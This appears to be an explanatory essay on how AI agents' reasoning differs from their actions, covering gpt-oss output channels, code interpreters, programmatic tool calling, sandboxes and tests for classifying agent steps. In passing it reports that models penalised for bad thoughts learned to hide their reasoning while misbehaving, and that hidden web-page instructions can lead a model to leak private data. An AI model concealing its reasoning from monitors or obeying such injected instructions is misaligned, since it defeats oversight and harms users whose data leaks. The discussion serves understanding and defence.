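OpenAI also trained the models to use two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter. Calls to these normally go to the analysis channel, although the models occasionally put them on the commentary channel. When a model is asked about the weather, a call to a developer's `get_current_weather` function belongs on the commentary channel, but a search for the forecast with the built-in browser normally goes to the analysis channel, as part of the chain of thought. Both calls fetch information from outside the model and return an observation.

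The channels sort output mainly by who should see it, which makes the arrangement easier to understand. According to the model card, they indicate the "intended visibility" of each message. A user who wants a forecast doesn't need to see the search any more than the reasoning around it.

The Python tool shows how far this can drift from the ordinary meaning of thinking. The model receives a description of the tool as a way to run code within the chain of thought, for "internal reasoning" and not for code that the user should see, such as code that makes a plot or a table. But the description also mentions a drive where the model can save files, and lists internet access as "UNKNOWN". A program that runs as internal reasoning might therefore leave a file behind or contact another computer. The tool also returns the program's output to the model, so the call isn't a thought by ReAct's definition,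 whatever channel it is on.

A message's channel affects whether the model can later find it in its context. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says a scaffold should keep analysis messages while the model is still working through its tool calls. Once the model has given a final answer, the scaffold should drop them all before the next turn, but function calls on the commentary channel can remain. Taken literally, this rule also removes built-in tool calls made on the analysis channel. If the model had saved a file with the Python tool, the file would still be on the drive, but the context would no longer contain the program that saved it. If the model had used a developer's own function to save the file, a record of the call could remain.

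The channel also affects how safe the text is. OpenAI deliberately did not train the chain of thought to the same safety standards as final answers. Its researchers had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" during training could learn to hide their thinking and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of either gpt-oss model, hoping that developers could monitor it for signs of misconduct.

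As a result, the reasoning may contain false or harmful material, or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. OpenAI advises developers to show users a summary instead, written by another model that also blocks harmful content.

This is a reasonable trade-off for text that stays inside the system. It is less reasonable for the built-in tool calls that share the channel, because a search query reaches an outside server whether or not the user sees it. A developer who took "analysis" to mean "harmless" might leave those calls unchecked, even though the analysis channel is the only one that comes with a warning about its safety standards.

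### How training turns a convention into a fact

The difference between thinking and acting is partly a convention that developers choose. OpenAI could have put Python calls on the commentary channel, and Anthropic has changed its advice, moving deliberation out of a tool and into reasoning text. Developers have this freedom mainly before training, because afterwards the model has learned one arrangement and may do badly with others.

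An early sign of this came from ReAct. When Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model to use the format, ReAct gave the worst results of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models further on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, then did better with ReAct than a 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompts.

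The gpt-oss models depend much more heavily on their format. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) warns companies that host the models that prompts in the wrong format will at least make function calling worse, and may cause compounding errors. *ReCUBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, in mini-SWE-agent with a standard chat format. The model made about 25 format errors per task, and when given extra tools for using the rest of the code repository, it never called any of them.

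Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, instead built a scaffold to fit the model's existing behavior. It was based on mini-SWE-agent, but it used Harmony throughout and offered the tools that the model seemed to have been trained to use. In this scaffold, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b had solved only 26% on the public leaderboard, against a published 62.4%. Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so the results don't show how much of the gap was due to format alone.

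OpenAI had not published a list of those tools. To find them, Mavrin gave the model 651 passages of reasoning from earlier agent runs, with no tools defined. In some cases it called a tool anyway, most often `container.exec`, which runs commands. The public logs of gpt-oss-120b similarly contained 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that was not defined in that scaffold. These calls could not edit a file, but they reflect a stable habit from training. When Mavrin added the tool, the problem disappeared.

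A model's description of its tools can differ from how it uses them. When Mavrin asked the model to list its tools for browsing a repository, it produced more than 170 names over repeated samples, most of them made up. It sometimes mentioned a tool for deleting files, for example, but never called one in any of the tests. Mavrin had to compare the names with the model's actual calls to work out which tools it had learned.

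Gupta and colleagues found habits in other models as well. GPT models prefer to edit code with an `apply_patch` command, and Grok 4.20 works better with separate tools for viewing and editing files than with one tool that does both, even though the functions are the same. The researchers advise developers to work with these preferences, which they call "a by-product of training".

OpenAI chose to put reasoning on one channel and calls to developers' functions on another, and it could have chosen a different format. But the gpt-oss models now write this way and work poorly when a scaffold expects something else, which anyone can test. Similarly, the placement of letters on a keyboard is arbitrary, but someone who has typed on one layout for years will make mistakes on another. The looser safety standard for reasoning also comes from how OpenAI trained the models, so a developer can't change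 it by renaming the analysis channel.

Training could have taught a single process to write two kinds of message, so the labels don't show that the network thinks by one process and acts by another. To tell which is true, researchers have to look inside the network or remove the format's template and see what remains.

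## Code interpreters: when running code is thinking and when it is acting

The gpt-oss models normally make their Python calls on the reasoning channel. This suits a program that only calculates, but an interpreter can also run a program that deletes files or moves money. Researchers first gave language models an interpreter to make their calculations more reliable. Within two years they were using it as a general way for agents to act, though the programs had hardly changed.

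### From arithmetic to action

In 2022, language models solving school maths problems in text often chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) had the model write the steps as a Python program and left the arithmetic to an interpreter. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes code that stores these three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price, and subtracts the result from Olivia's money. Python runs the code and calculates that she has $8 left.

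On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex answered 72.0% correctly when it wrote programs and 65.6% when it reasoned in text. The gap was much wider when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy was about 61% with programs and a little over 20% with reasoning in text. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical for large and small numbers, so most of the errors came from the arithmetic.

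If working out a sum in one's head is thinking, then a code interpreter that works out the sum for a model does some of the thinking, but only the mechanical part. For example, when asked how many vegetables someone has, the model classifies a cauliflower as a vegetable and leaves out a fridge as it writes the program, and Python then adds up the quantities.

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing, and took the result as the answer without returning it to the model. They mention that a scaffold could instead run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, which is roughly what agents do now.

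Some steps, such as detecting sarcasm, are very hard to write as a program. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model call a function for such a step even though no one has written it. Python runs the program line by line. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and writes what the variables should be after that line. Python then continues from those values. In a three-line example, Python sets a counter to 0, the model classifies the phrase "you don't say" as sarcastic and raises the counter to 1, and Python adds another 1.

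On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, this method scored 84%, compared with 72% for ordinary chain of thought. Python alone scored 48%, because it failed on almost every task that needed judgement about language. The model alone scored 57% when it simulated the whole program, and 63% when it also wrote out the variables as it went. The model was text-davinci-003, from 2022, and a current one would probably simulate code much better. The design is still instructive because, within a single program, the interpreter runs every line that Python can execute and the model simulates the rest.

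Li, Liang and colleagues also used the method to control a robot. Some of the program's functions now ran object detectors or moved the robot's arm, so the model could judge which pieces of trash were compostable and the robot could pick them up. They warn that their system runs the model's code as if it were always benign, and that it would need further safeguards outside the laboratory.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) went further and made code the agent's only way of acting on its environment. In its framework, CodeAct, every action is a piece of Python, and the output or error message is the next observation. Models are trained on a lot of code, so they need less help with Python than with a special format for tool calls. Code also has loops, so a CodeAct agent can process a whole list in one action instead of making a separate tool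 call for each item.

On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4% of the time with code and 53.7% with calls written as text. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, although many of the weaker models solved almost nothing in any format.

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) treated tool use as part of thinking. It introduced o3 and o4-mini, two models that could use tools to crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture within their chain of thought. Each altered picture gave the model something new to look at, so these steps aren't thoughts in ReAct's sense. Calling them thinking is still reasonable, because they help the model interpret the picture, much as tilting a photograph helps a person read a street sign. The results were good, including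 95.7% on a visual search test called V*, although OpenAI noted that the models sometimes manipulated images unnecessarily.

### One program in four settings

Suppose a shop owes refunds on three overdue orders, and a model writes this program:

```
orders = {"A1": 40, "A2": 25, "A3": 35}
total = 0
for order, amount in orders.items():
    refund(order, amount)
    total = total + amount
print(total)
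```

The amounts are in dollars, and the program prints 100. It doesn't define `refund`, so the effect of that line depends on what the person who set up the interpreter attached to the name.

**(a) Simulated in text.** The model can work through the program in its chain of thought, writing that the total is 40, then 65, then 100, and noting after each step that the refund has gone through, but no customer gets any money. Under Chain of Code, Python would do the additions, fail at `refund` because it is undefined, and leave that line to the model. The run leaves only text in the context. That text could still cause trouble if the model later treated it as a record of real payments, much as a ReAct model could reason from an observation it had made up.

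**(b) A closed sandbox.** Python runs the whole program, but the sandbox has no network and `refund` is a stub, a stand-in that does none of the real work. Researchers use stubs to test agents safely. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which compares ways to call tools, used stubs that recorded their arguments and returned them without contacting any outside service. The researchers could then check which functions a model had called and with what arguments.

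A model can't always tell from the output that it has called a stub. OpenAI publishes sample code for a shell tool that runs no commands and returns a message saying that the shell is not available and needs to be implemented first. A model that receives this message can tell the user that nothing has happened. But if the `refund` stub only returns its arguments, the program prints 100, and the model has no sign that the payments weren't real.

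**(c) A container that keeps files.** Here, `refund` adds a line to a file of refunds to be paid, and the file remains after the program ends. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the service sets aside an idle container after about five minutes, and a developer can restore it within 30 days of its creation. OpenAI's containers also keep their files until they expire. In one OpenAI example, a follow-up request has the model open a table in the container and report the top candidate.

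Suppose an agent runs a program that saves a file listing people to pay. No money has moved when the program ends, but if the agent opens the file in a later session and pays everyone listed, the program will have determined who gets paid. This example illustrates why CoALA counts writing to long-term memory as part of execution.

**(d) A live payment tool.** Now `refund` sends a request to a payment service. Three customers receive $40, $25 and $35, and the program prints 100.

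| Setting | What `refund` does | After one run | After a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Simulated in text | The model writes that the refund went through | Some text in the context | More text |
| (b) Closed sandbox | Returns its arguments | No lasting change | No lasting change |
| (c) Container that keeps files | Adds a line to a file | Three refunds listed | Six refunds listed |
| (d) Live payment tool | Pays the customer | Customers have $100 | Customers have $200, unless the service rejects duplicates |

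A second run is a practical concern because, on Anthropic's service, a call that gets no reply within about four minutes raises an error inside the program, and Claude typically tries again. If the payment went through and only the confirmation was late, the customer could get the money twice. OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where they can, so that repeating a call has no further effect. The addition doesn't need this precaution because the result is 100 however many times Python runs it.

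A reviewer who has only the text of the program can't tell which row of the table applies. Some programs don't leave this open. The one about Olivia's bagels calls no outside function and writes no file, so it only calculates wherever it runs. For the refund program, the reviewer also needs to know what `refund` refers to on the machine in question. (Whether a model that can't detect the stub has at least attempted a refund is a separate matter, which depends on what counts as acting.)

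### How programmatic tool calling works

With a live payment tool, there are two ways to make the refunds. In ordinary tool calling, the model can request a refund, receive the result and then request the next one. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes all three calls. On Anthropic's service, this works as follows:

1. The developer marks `refund` as a function that code is allowed to call.
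2. Claude writes the program and starts it in a sandboxed container.
3. At the first call to `refund`, the program pauses. Anthropic's server sends the developer's software a request to refund order A1, with a note that the request came from running code and not directly from Claude.
4. The developer's software makes the payment and returns the result. The result goes to the paused program, which continues from where it stopped.
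5. The loop reaches the second order and then the third, and the program pauses for each in the same way.
6. The program ends. Claude receives the printed output, 100, and writes a reply to the user.

Claude produces no tokens between the second step and the last. The three results from the payment service never enter its context.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar arrangement in which the model writes JavaScript. A program can also start several calls at once. In OpenAI's main example, the program fetches a product's stock and demand at the same time and gets 42 units available and 31 requested. It then computes the shortage as the larger of 31 − 42 and 0, which is 0, and returns one line with all three figures.

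Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, write the difference as two rules for how the context grows. In simplified notation, cₜ is again the context at turn t, and ⊕ means adding text to the end. In ordinary tool calling,

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ₊₁

where aₜ is the tool call and oₜ₊₁ is its result. In programmatic tool calling,

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ ρₜ ⊕ rₜ

where ρₜ is the whole program and rₜ is only what it prints. If the model requests the refunds one at a time, the first rule adds three calls and three results. The second adds one program and the number 100. The program can keep the individual results in its variables, but this one doesn't store them, so they are lost.

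### Decisions the model makes in advance

The refunds involve very little choice once the program is running. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an example with more choice. A user asks which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget for the quarter. Claude's program fetches everyone's expenses, adds them up, compares each total with the limit for that person's level, and prints the names of those who are over. The program processes more than 2,000 expense items, and Claude receives only the two or three names it prints.

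With ordinary tool calls, Claude would have read the items and made the 20 comparisons itself. Now Python makes them, and Claude has no chance to notice anything it didn't write a rule for, such as the same hotel bill appearing under two names.

A program can also choose later tool calls. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program looks up the size of a file, then calls one tool to read the whole file if it is small or another to get a summary if it is large. In another example, a program checks servers one by one and stops at the first healthy one. Claude writes these programs without knowing the file's size or the state of the servers, so it doesn't know which calls will follow. The interpreter selects the calls by applying Claude's rule when it runs the program.

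In the two-part picture, the model decides on the next step and the execution side carries it out. Here the execution side also selects the next step, but only by a rule the model has fixed. A standing order works similarly, since the customer decides once and the bank then pays every month without asking. It would be a stretch to say that the bank or the interpreter has thought about what to do. But the model has finished thinking before the facts are available, so "the model thinks, then the tool acts" no longer describes any single call well.

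The program's results depend on how well the model predicted what might happen. The refund program ignores what `refund` returns. Suppose the payment service returns a message on the second call that it has already refunded order A2. The program still adds 25, moves on to A3 and prints 100. Claude may then tell the user that $100 has gone out when only $75 has. If Claude had made the calls one at a time, it would have received the message before requesting the third refund.

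A better program would check each result, and models often write such checks, but they can't write one for a problem they haven't anticipated. *I-PTC* (2026) points out that under existing methods, the model often commits to a full program before any tool has returned anything, and that a wrong assumption about a tool may force it to start again. It proposes a persistent environment, like a programmer's notebook, in which the model can write a program in pieces and repair the piece that fails. Starting again does little harm if the program only calculates. But if the refund program fails after its second payment, two customers already have their money, and starting again could pay them a second time.

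OpenAI recommends direct tool calls when each result needs fresh judgement from the model. It also recommends them by default for actions that change something or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". By this advice, the refund program should only find the overdue orders and add up the amounts, and the model should then request the refunds through direct calls.

Anthropic is less strict. It suggests programmatic calling for operations that are safe to repeat, and Claude for Excel uses it to both read and modify spreadsheets with thousands of rows, where a separate model step for every changed cell would be too slow. However, Anthropic doesn't let programs call its tools for operating a computer or a browser, so Claude has to call them directly. One likely reason is that these tools return screenshots, while a program can receive only text.

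When the developer runs the tool, programmatic tool calling still keeps a gap between proposing an action and executing it. Each refund reaches the developer's software as a separate request, with an order number and an amount, and the software can refuse it. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, including calls from a program, and to require approval for high-impact actions regardless of what makes the call. A developer who follows this advice can still stop a bad refund, but the model no longer has a chance to change course after the first refund.

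### When programs help

In Anthropic's measurements, programmatic tool calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a benchmark of project-management tasks with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, which covers customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%.

The difference in cost comes from the tasks. On τ²-bench, each turn involves only one or two calls in sequence, so a program has little to combine, and starting a container and writing a script add overhead. If Claude has to reason about each result before making the next call, the script still has to return each result to the model. Programs save most when the model can state its rule in advance and apply it to many items.

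Accuracy sometimes improves as well. On two web research benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, adding programmatic calling to basic search tools raised performance by an average of 11% and reduced input tokens by 24%. Search results contain a lot of irrelevant text, and a program can filter it out before it reaches the model, which seems to help the model think.

Li, He and colleagues found that the advantage of programs over ordinary tool calls grew with the amount of data. They built tasks in four sizes, roughly doubling the data each time and leaving the instructions unchanged. With ordinary tool calls, the proportion of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% at the smallest size to 42% at the largest. With programs, it stayed above 90%. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of programs, because the researchers designed the tasks to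 suit them and kept only those that the same model had solved with programs at every size.

They also trained small Qwen3 models to work this way. Before training, these models gained little from programs and often scored lowest with them. After training on programs, they did better than models trained on ordinary calls, even in tests that allowed only ordinary calls. Li, He and colleagues suggest that programs let a model apply what it already knows about coding to tool use. If so, some of what a model learns about organising its actions applies to both formats.

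### The limits of a sandbox

A closed sandbox provides little more than the processor and memory a calculation needs, so a developer can treat any code that runs inside it as calculation. But much useful work needs outside data or software, which is why developers open the sandbox a little at a time.

OpenAI's hosted containers have no outgoing network access by default. To enable it, an administrator must list the domains the organisation permits, and each request must then name the ones it needs. In a sample request, the model is allowed to reach GitHub and two sites that distribute Python packages, and is told to install some packages, fetch release pages and write a digest. Xu and colleagues describe how all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that enforces the list. The proxy also protects passwords and access keys. The container holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces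 with the real key when traffic goes to an approved destination, so code written by the model can use a key without being able to read it.

These controls are sensible, but a list of allowed domains restricts only where requests go. Code may be able to download a package from a domain and upload a customer database to the same one. OpenAI warns that a web page may contain hidden instructions that lead the model to send out private data, and tells developers to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive it. That condition is hard to meet for any site where strangers can open accounts.

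A program without network access can still do harm if it can call tools. In OpenAI's version of programmatic tool calling, each program runs in a new environment with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other software. With a live `refund` tool, the program still pays out $100, because the developer's software receives the requests and makes the payments. OpenAI also lets these programs call a shell, and the developer may have given that shell network access. Finding out what a program can affect therefore means checking every tool it can call and everything those tools can reach.

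Information can also cross the boundary in the other direction. Anthropic cautions that a tool result is a string that may contain commands, which could run if the program interprets the string as code. The model wouldn't have written those commands, and it might never receive them because the result goes straight to the program.

A well-designed sandbox still has to work as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxed environments as the means of containing models during research. A month earlier, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

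A developer could test the refund program safely by replacing `refund` with a stub that contains no payment code, or by keeping the real function and relying on the sandbox to block its connection to the payment service. Both tests print 100 if the real function ignores connection errors, and neither pays anyone. If the network rules later fail, only the test with the real function will send money to customers.

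## Tests for telling an action from a thought

The refund program only did calculations when it ran in a closed sandbox, but it paid three customers when it had a live payment tool. Most people would readily say that only the second run was an action. A web search or a note that an agent writes to itself is harder to classify, because the usual reasons for calling something an action support different answers.

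Five of those reasons are clear enough to use as tests. Some come from theories about a slightly different distinction, such as the one between an agent and its surroundings, so they need a little adapting before they can be compared.

### Place and effect

The simplest test uses location alone. A step is an action if anything leaves the process that runs the model, and a thought otherwise. The test needs an exemption for text that the scaffold only puts back into the model's context, because the server hands every token to the scaffold and every token would otherwise count as an action. With that exemption, a chain of thought counts as thought and a command sent to the user's laptop counts as an action.

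Anyone with a complete record of the traffic can apply the place test without having an opinion about minds. But the test doesn't distinguish harmless messages from disastrous ones, since a request for the time and a command to wipe a disk both leave the process.

The effect test is closer to what most people care about. A step is an action if it changes the state of something outside the agent. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* builds this test into the definition of its reasoning space. Let s be the state of the outside world, including databases, servers and the user's session. An external action a moves the world to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). For a reasoning step z, the rule is

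T(s′ | s, z) = δ(s′ − s)

which means that the world is certain to stay as it was. Reasoning does use up tokens and time, and the framework lets designers penalise waste, but it doesn't count the cost as a change in the world.

The equation is a definition, so it can't guarantee anything about a real agent. If a developer labels a step as reasoning but the step writes to a database, the equation is false for that step.

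People often also ask whether anyone can undo the change. OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra uses this test to let the model do reversible work without asking. Reversibility is a matter of degree, though. Restoring a deleted file takes a minute if there is a backup, and may be impossible if there isn't. And because a reversible change is still a change, the test is better at separating serious actions from minor ones than at separating actions from thoughts.

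### Purpose, and a game of Tetris

A step can also count as thought because of its purpose. Kirsh and Maglio's *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) calls an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose main function is to improve the agent's thinking, by reducing the memory it needs, the number of mental steps or the chance of error. Leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder and scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite are both epistemic actions.

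Kirsh and Maglio studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which shapes fall one at a time. The player turns each shape and shifts it sideways to fill complete rows. Every keystroke moves a shape either towards its final position or away from it, so moves with no practical use are easy to identify.

If players decided where a shape should go before moving it, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 rotations on average. Players rotated shapes more than that, and sometimes began within a tenth of a second, before the whole shape had appeared.

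Some of the extra moves make sense only as ways to get information. At medium speed, a shape can take about half a second to appear fully, and turning it exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn a half-hidden shape when neither the visible part nor its column was enough to identify it, though none of them reported noticing that shapes start in different columns. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the shape to the wall and back again, apparently to count the columns. On average they did this from 19 or 20 squares up, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops. The detour can't be meant to reach a good position, because it takes the shape away from the column the player wants.

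Turning a shape on the screen also saves mental work. A player can make a quarter turn in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas imagining the same turn takes about 800 to 1,200. The second figure is a rough estimate from pilot tests on three players, but the gap is large. Evidence on whether better players make more of these moves is mixed.

Kirsh and Maglio still class epistemic actions as actions, but with a different purpose. Turning their distinction into a test requires a further, controversial assumption that a step counts as thought when its main purpose is epistemic.

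The purpose test is also the hardest of the five to apply, because one move can serve both purposes. Turning a shape to its final orientation may also help the player recognise it. Kirsh and Maglio inferred purposes from patterns over many moves, such as how often players turned a shape when that would tell them nothing new. Researchers could do the same for an agent's searches by checking whether it still searches when the answer is already in its context.

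### Control and permission

Reinforcement learning treats an agent as something that observes, acts and receives rewards, so it needs a rule for where the agent ends. The standard textbook rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This usually puts the boundary inside the body, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles belong to the environment. Rewards are also external, even if the robot's own computer calculates them, because they define the agent's task and the agent must not be able to set them at will. Something can be part of the environment even if the agent fully understands it, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

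Under the control test, adapted to single steps, a step is an action if its result depends on something the agent can't freely set. The textbook account allows for purely mental actions, such as choosing what to think about, so it doesn't itself equate the inside of the boundary with thinking.

The rule also leaves designers free to choose where to draw the boundary. A driver's actions could be muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, or decisions about which town to drive to, and each choice puts the boundary somewhere else. Designers can often treat a step that prepares the agent's input as part of either the agent or the environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that when designers use approximate methods, even the best possible value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation, depends on this choice.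 A scaffold that cuts the middle out of a long tool result is performing such a step, and nothing about the cut determines whether it belongs to the agent or the environment.

Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift during learning, as the agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a folder that an agent can only read is a source of observations. Once the agent can also write to the folder, some of what it reads there is its own work.

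The permission test, which comes more from office practice than from science, counts a step as an action if the agent needs someone's authority to take it. LangChain's approval modes roughly follow this test, letting read-only tools run without approval. The specification format in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* records an agent's permissions in a file. In its example, an agent that reviews code may use only two GitHub tools, one to fetch a proposed change and one to post a comment. The same file caps the agent at 50,000 tokens, which limits how much it may think, so even reasoning can need permission once it uses enough tokens.

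This test depends more openly on human decisions than the other four. Two companies can run identical agents and get different answers because their rules differ.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a company that sells office furniture has an agent in its accounts department. In one week, the agent takes these steps:

- Before the company extends credit, the agent searches the web for a customer's full name and the word "bankruptcy".
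- It writes "check the delivery address before invoicing" in a memory file that it will read in later sessions and that nobody else uses.
- It runs a program for ten hours on a rented computer, at $3 an hour, to find the cheapest delivery routes. The program has no network access and prints one list.
- It starts a second agent to deal with unpaid invoices.
- It advises the manager to drop a supplier, and the manager does.

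| Step | Place | Effect | Purpose | Control | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a customer's name | Action | Action, though a slight one | Thought | Action | Action, if the company restricts personal data |
| Note in its own memory file | Action | Action, easy to undo | Thought | Thought | Thought, as a rule |
| Ten-hour calculation | Action | Thought, apart from the bill | Thought | Action | Action |
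| Starting a second agent | Depends on where it runs | Depends on what it does | Depends on its job | Action | Action |
| Advice that a person follows | Action | Action, through the person | Action | Action | Thought |

No step gets the same answer from all five tests.

The purpose test classes a search containing a customer's name as thought, because the agent is trying to find something out, but the place test classes it as action, because the name has gone to another company. The effect test almost fails to detect this, since the only change outside the agent may be a line in the search company's log. That line is a trivial change to a computer but possibly a serious disclosure, and the agent can't take the name back.

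Kirsh and Maglio suggested that a theory of planning should track both the physical state of the game, in their case Tetris, and what the player knows. A player who moves a shape to the wall and back leaves the board as it was, but now knows which column the shape is in. An agent's web search also leaves the world almost unchanged, but it gives information to the search company as well as to the agent. A developer who classifies steps by what the agent learns will overlook what the company learns.

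Under *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, writing a note to a memory file counts as both internal and external, because the framework makes memory part of the agent's internal state, separate from the outside world, but lists file system operations among external actions. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives writing data to a memory location as an example of an internally directed action, and CoALA also treats memory as internal.

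The control test suggests that the note is a thought, because the agent can write anything it likes in the file. As with the reminder about the budget notes, that result would change if someone else started editing the file. The result of the effect test would stay the same, since the file changes either way. The note is easy to undo, but only until the agent acts on it, because deleting it next month won't recall an invoice already sent to a different address.

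Judged by its purpose, the calculation is purely thought, and the sandbox keeps the program from changing anything. The tests disagree mainly about the $30. In the equation for reasoning steps, using resources doesn't count as changing the world. That simplification is fair when a step costs a fraction of a cent, but less so when the money leaves the company's bank account, because a bank balance is as much a part of the outside world as a database is. Under the permission test, the spending does count as an action, since somebody has to agree to pay.

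The control test counts the calculation as an action for an unrelated reason. The agent can write any program but can't decide what the shortest route is. By the same reasoning, using a pocket calculator is an action, so the test seems too strict if the aim is to isolate thinking.

The place test gives its oddest result when one agent instructs a second. If both agents run on the same servers, the first agent's instructions go to the scaffold and then into a model's context, as a chain of thought does, so the test's exemption for such text would make the step a thought. If the second agent runs on another company's servers, the same instructions would be an action. A user waiting for a result could hardly tell the two cases apart.

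The purpose and effect of delegating to a second agent depend on the assignment. Asking it only to list the unpaid invoices is epistemic, because this saves the first agent memory and effort. Asking it to email the customers who owe money is pragmatic. The first agent may leave open which of these it wants by writing "deal with the unpaid invoices". The control test avoids this ambiguity, because the first agent chooses the instructions but not what the second agent does with them. LangChain's coding agent normally needs approval before it hands work to another agent, which is sensible when one approval may cover dozens of later steps.

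Only the permission test classifies the agent's advice to drop the supplier as thought. The agent needs nobody's authority to make a recommendation, and the manager already has the authority to drop a supplier. But the supplier lost a contract it would have kept if the agent had written something else. That loss is an effect of the agent's step only if we trace effects through another person's free decision. We usually do this to some extent with people. For example, a client ruined by a consultant's advice will hold the consultant partly responsible, even though the client made the decision.

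This case matters most for systems that only answer questions, because they affect the world mainly through their answers. A permission test would make such a system appear never to act.

### Is thinking a kind of acting?

The disagreement over the rented computer is an instance of an older argument in artificial intelligence that treats thinking as a kind of acting. The argument has these steps.

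1. Computing takes time, and often money, that an agent could have spent on something else.
2. An agent can often choose whether to go on computing, and what to compute.
3. If an agent can choose a step, at a cost, for the sake of what the step leads to, then the step is an action.
4. Therefore computing is an action, at least when the agent chooses it.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, illustrates the first premise with a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In the paper's formal account, an agent that is still thinking outputs a "null action" while the environment keeps changing. Seen from outside, the agent does nothing while it thinks, and this delay can be harmful.

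The best-known version of the argument is a theory of metareasoning, which means reasoning about how to reason. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step in a game program's search as a decision "in the same sense as actions in the world". They value a search step by how much it is likely to improve the move the program finally makes. Let α be the estimated value of the best move found so far. Suppose the program could examine some other move more closely, and let p(x) be the probability density of the value x that it would then assign to that move. The expected benefit of looking is

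∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x from α to ∞

Values below α contribute nothing, because the program would then play the move it already prefers.

For example, say the best move so far is worth 10. Another move looks worth 8, but a closer look would raise that estimate to 14 with probability 0.25 and lower it to 6 with probability 0.75. The expected benefit of the closer look is 0.25 × (14 − 10) = 1. The program should look if the resources this uses are worth 0.4, but make its move if they are worth 1.5.

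Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* reports the effect of this on a program that plays Othello. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves which can't affect the result. When the opponent looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games and lost two. Eight games are too few to settle which program is stronger, but Russell's examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million, a large saving in computation.

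The same theory gives a limit for the delivery routes. *Perfect information* is what the agent would know if it could compute everything, and its value is the improvement that such knowledge would bring on average. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that, under the best policy,

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of one computation

If knowing the ideal routes would save the company $60 on average, and each hour counts as one computation costing $3, the best policy computes for no more than 20 hours on average. Beyond that, the computation would cost more than the ideal routes would save.

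Finding the best policy within that limit is harder. A common shortcut is to assume that at most one more computation is possible and stop if it isn't worthwhile. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever this shortcut leads to computing, the best policy does too. But the shortcut can stop too early, because two hours of work may produce an answer when one hour would produce nothing. Russell and Wefald also acknowledge that the single-step assumption is untenable in general.

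So computation uses resources, and a program can usefully choose among computations. The weak point is the premise about choice, which can't hold for every computation. Choosing what to compute is itself a computation, so if every computation had to be chosen first, an agent would never begin. Russell and Subramanian add that, in practice, deciding how best to think takes time and is often harder than the original problem. They propose instead judging whole programs by how well each does with the time and machine available. The program's designer then makes many of the choices about thinking.

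Language models fit that description. Nothing in the model controls whether the network will run for the next token. The length of the chain of thought can vary, but developers can partly control it by setting the amount of reasoning in Harmony's system message.

The third premise defines "action" broadly, which is reasonable in a theory of choice but limits what we can infer from the conclusion. Russell and Wefald's procedure still has two stages. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, and then makes the move that looks best. A computation has value in this procedure only because it may change the move.

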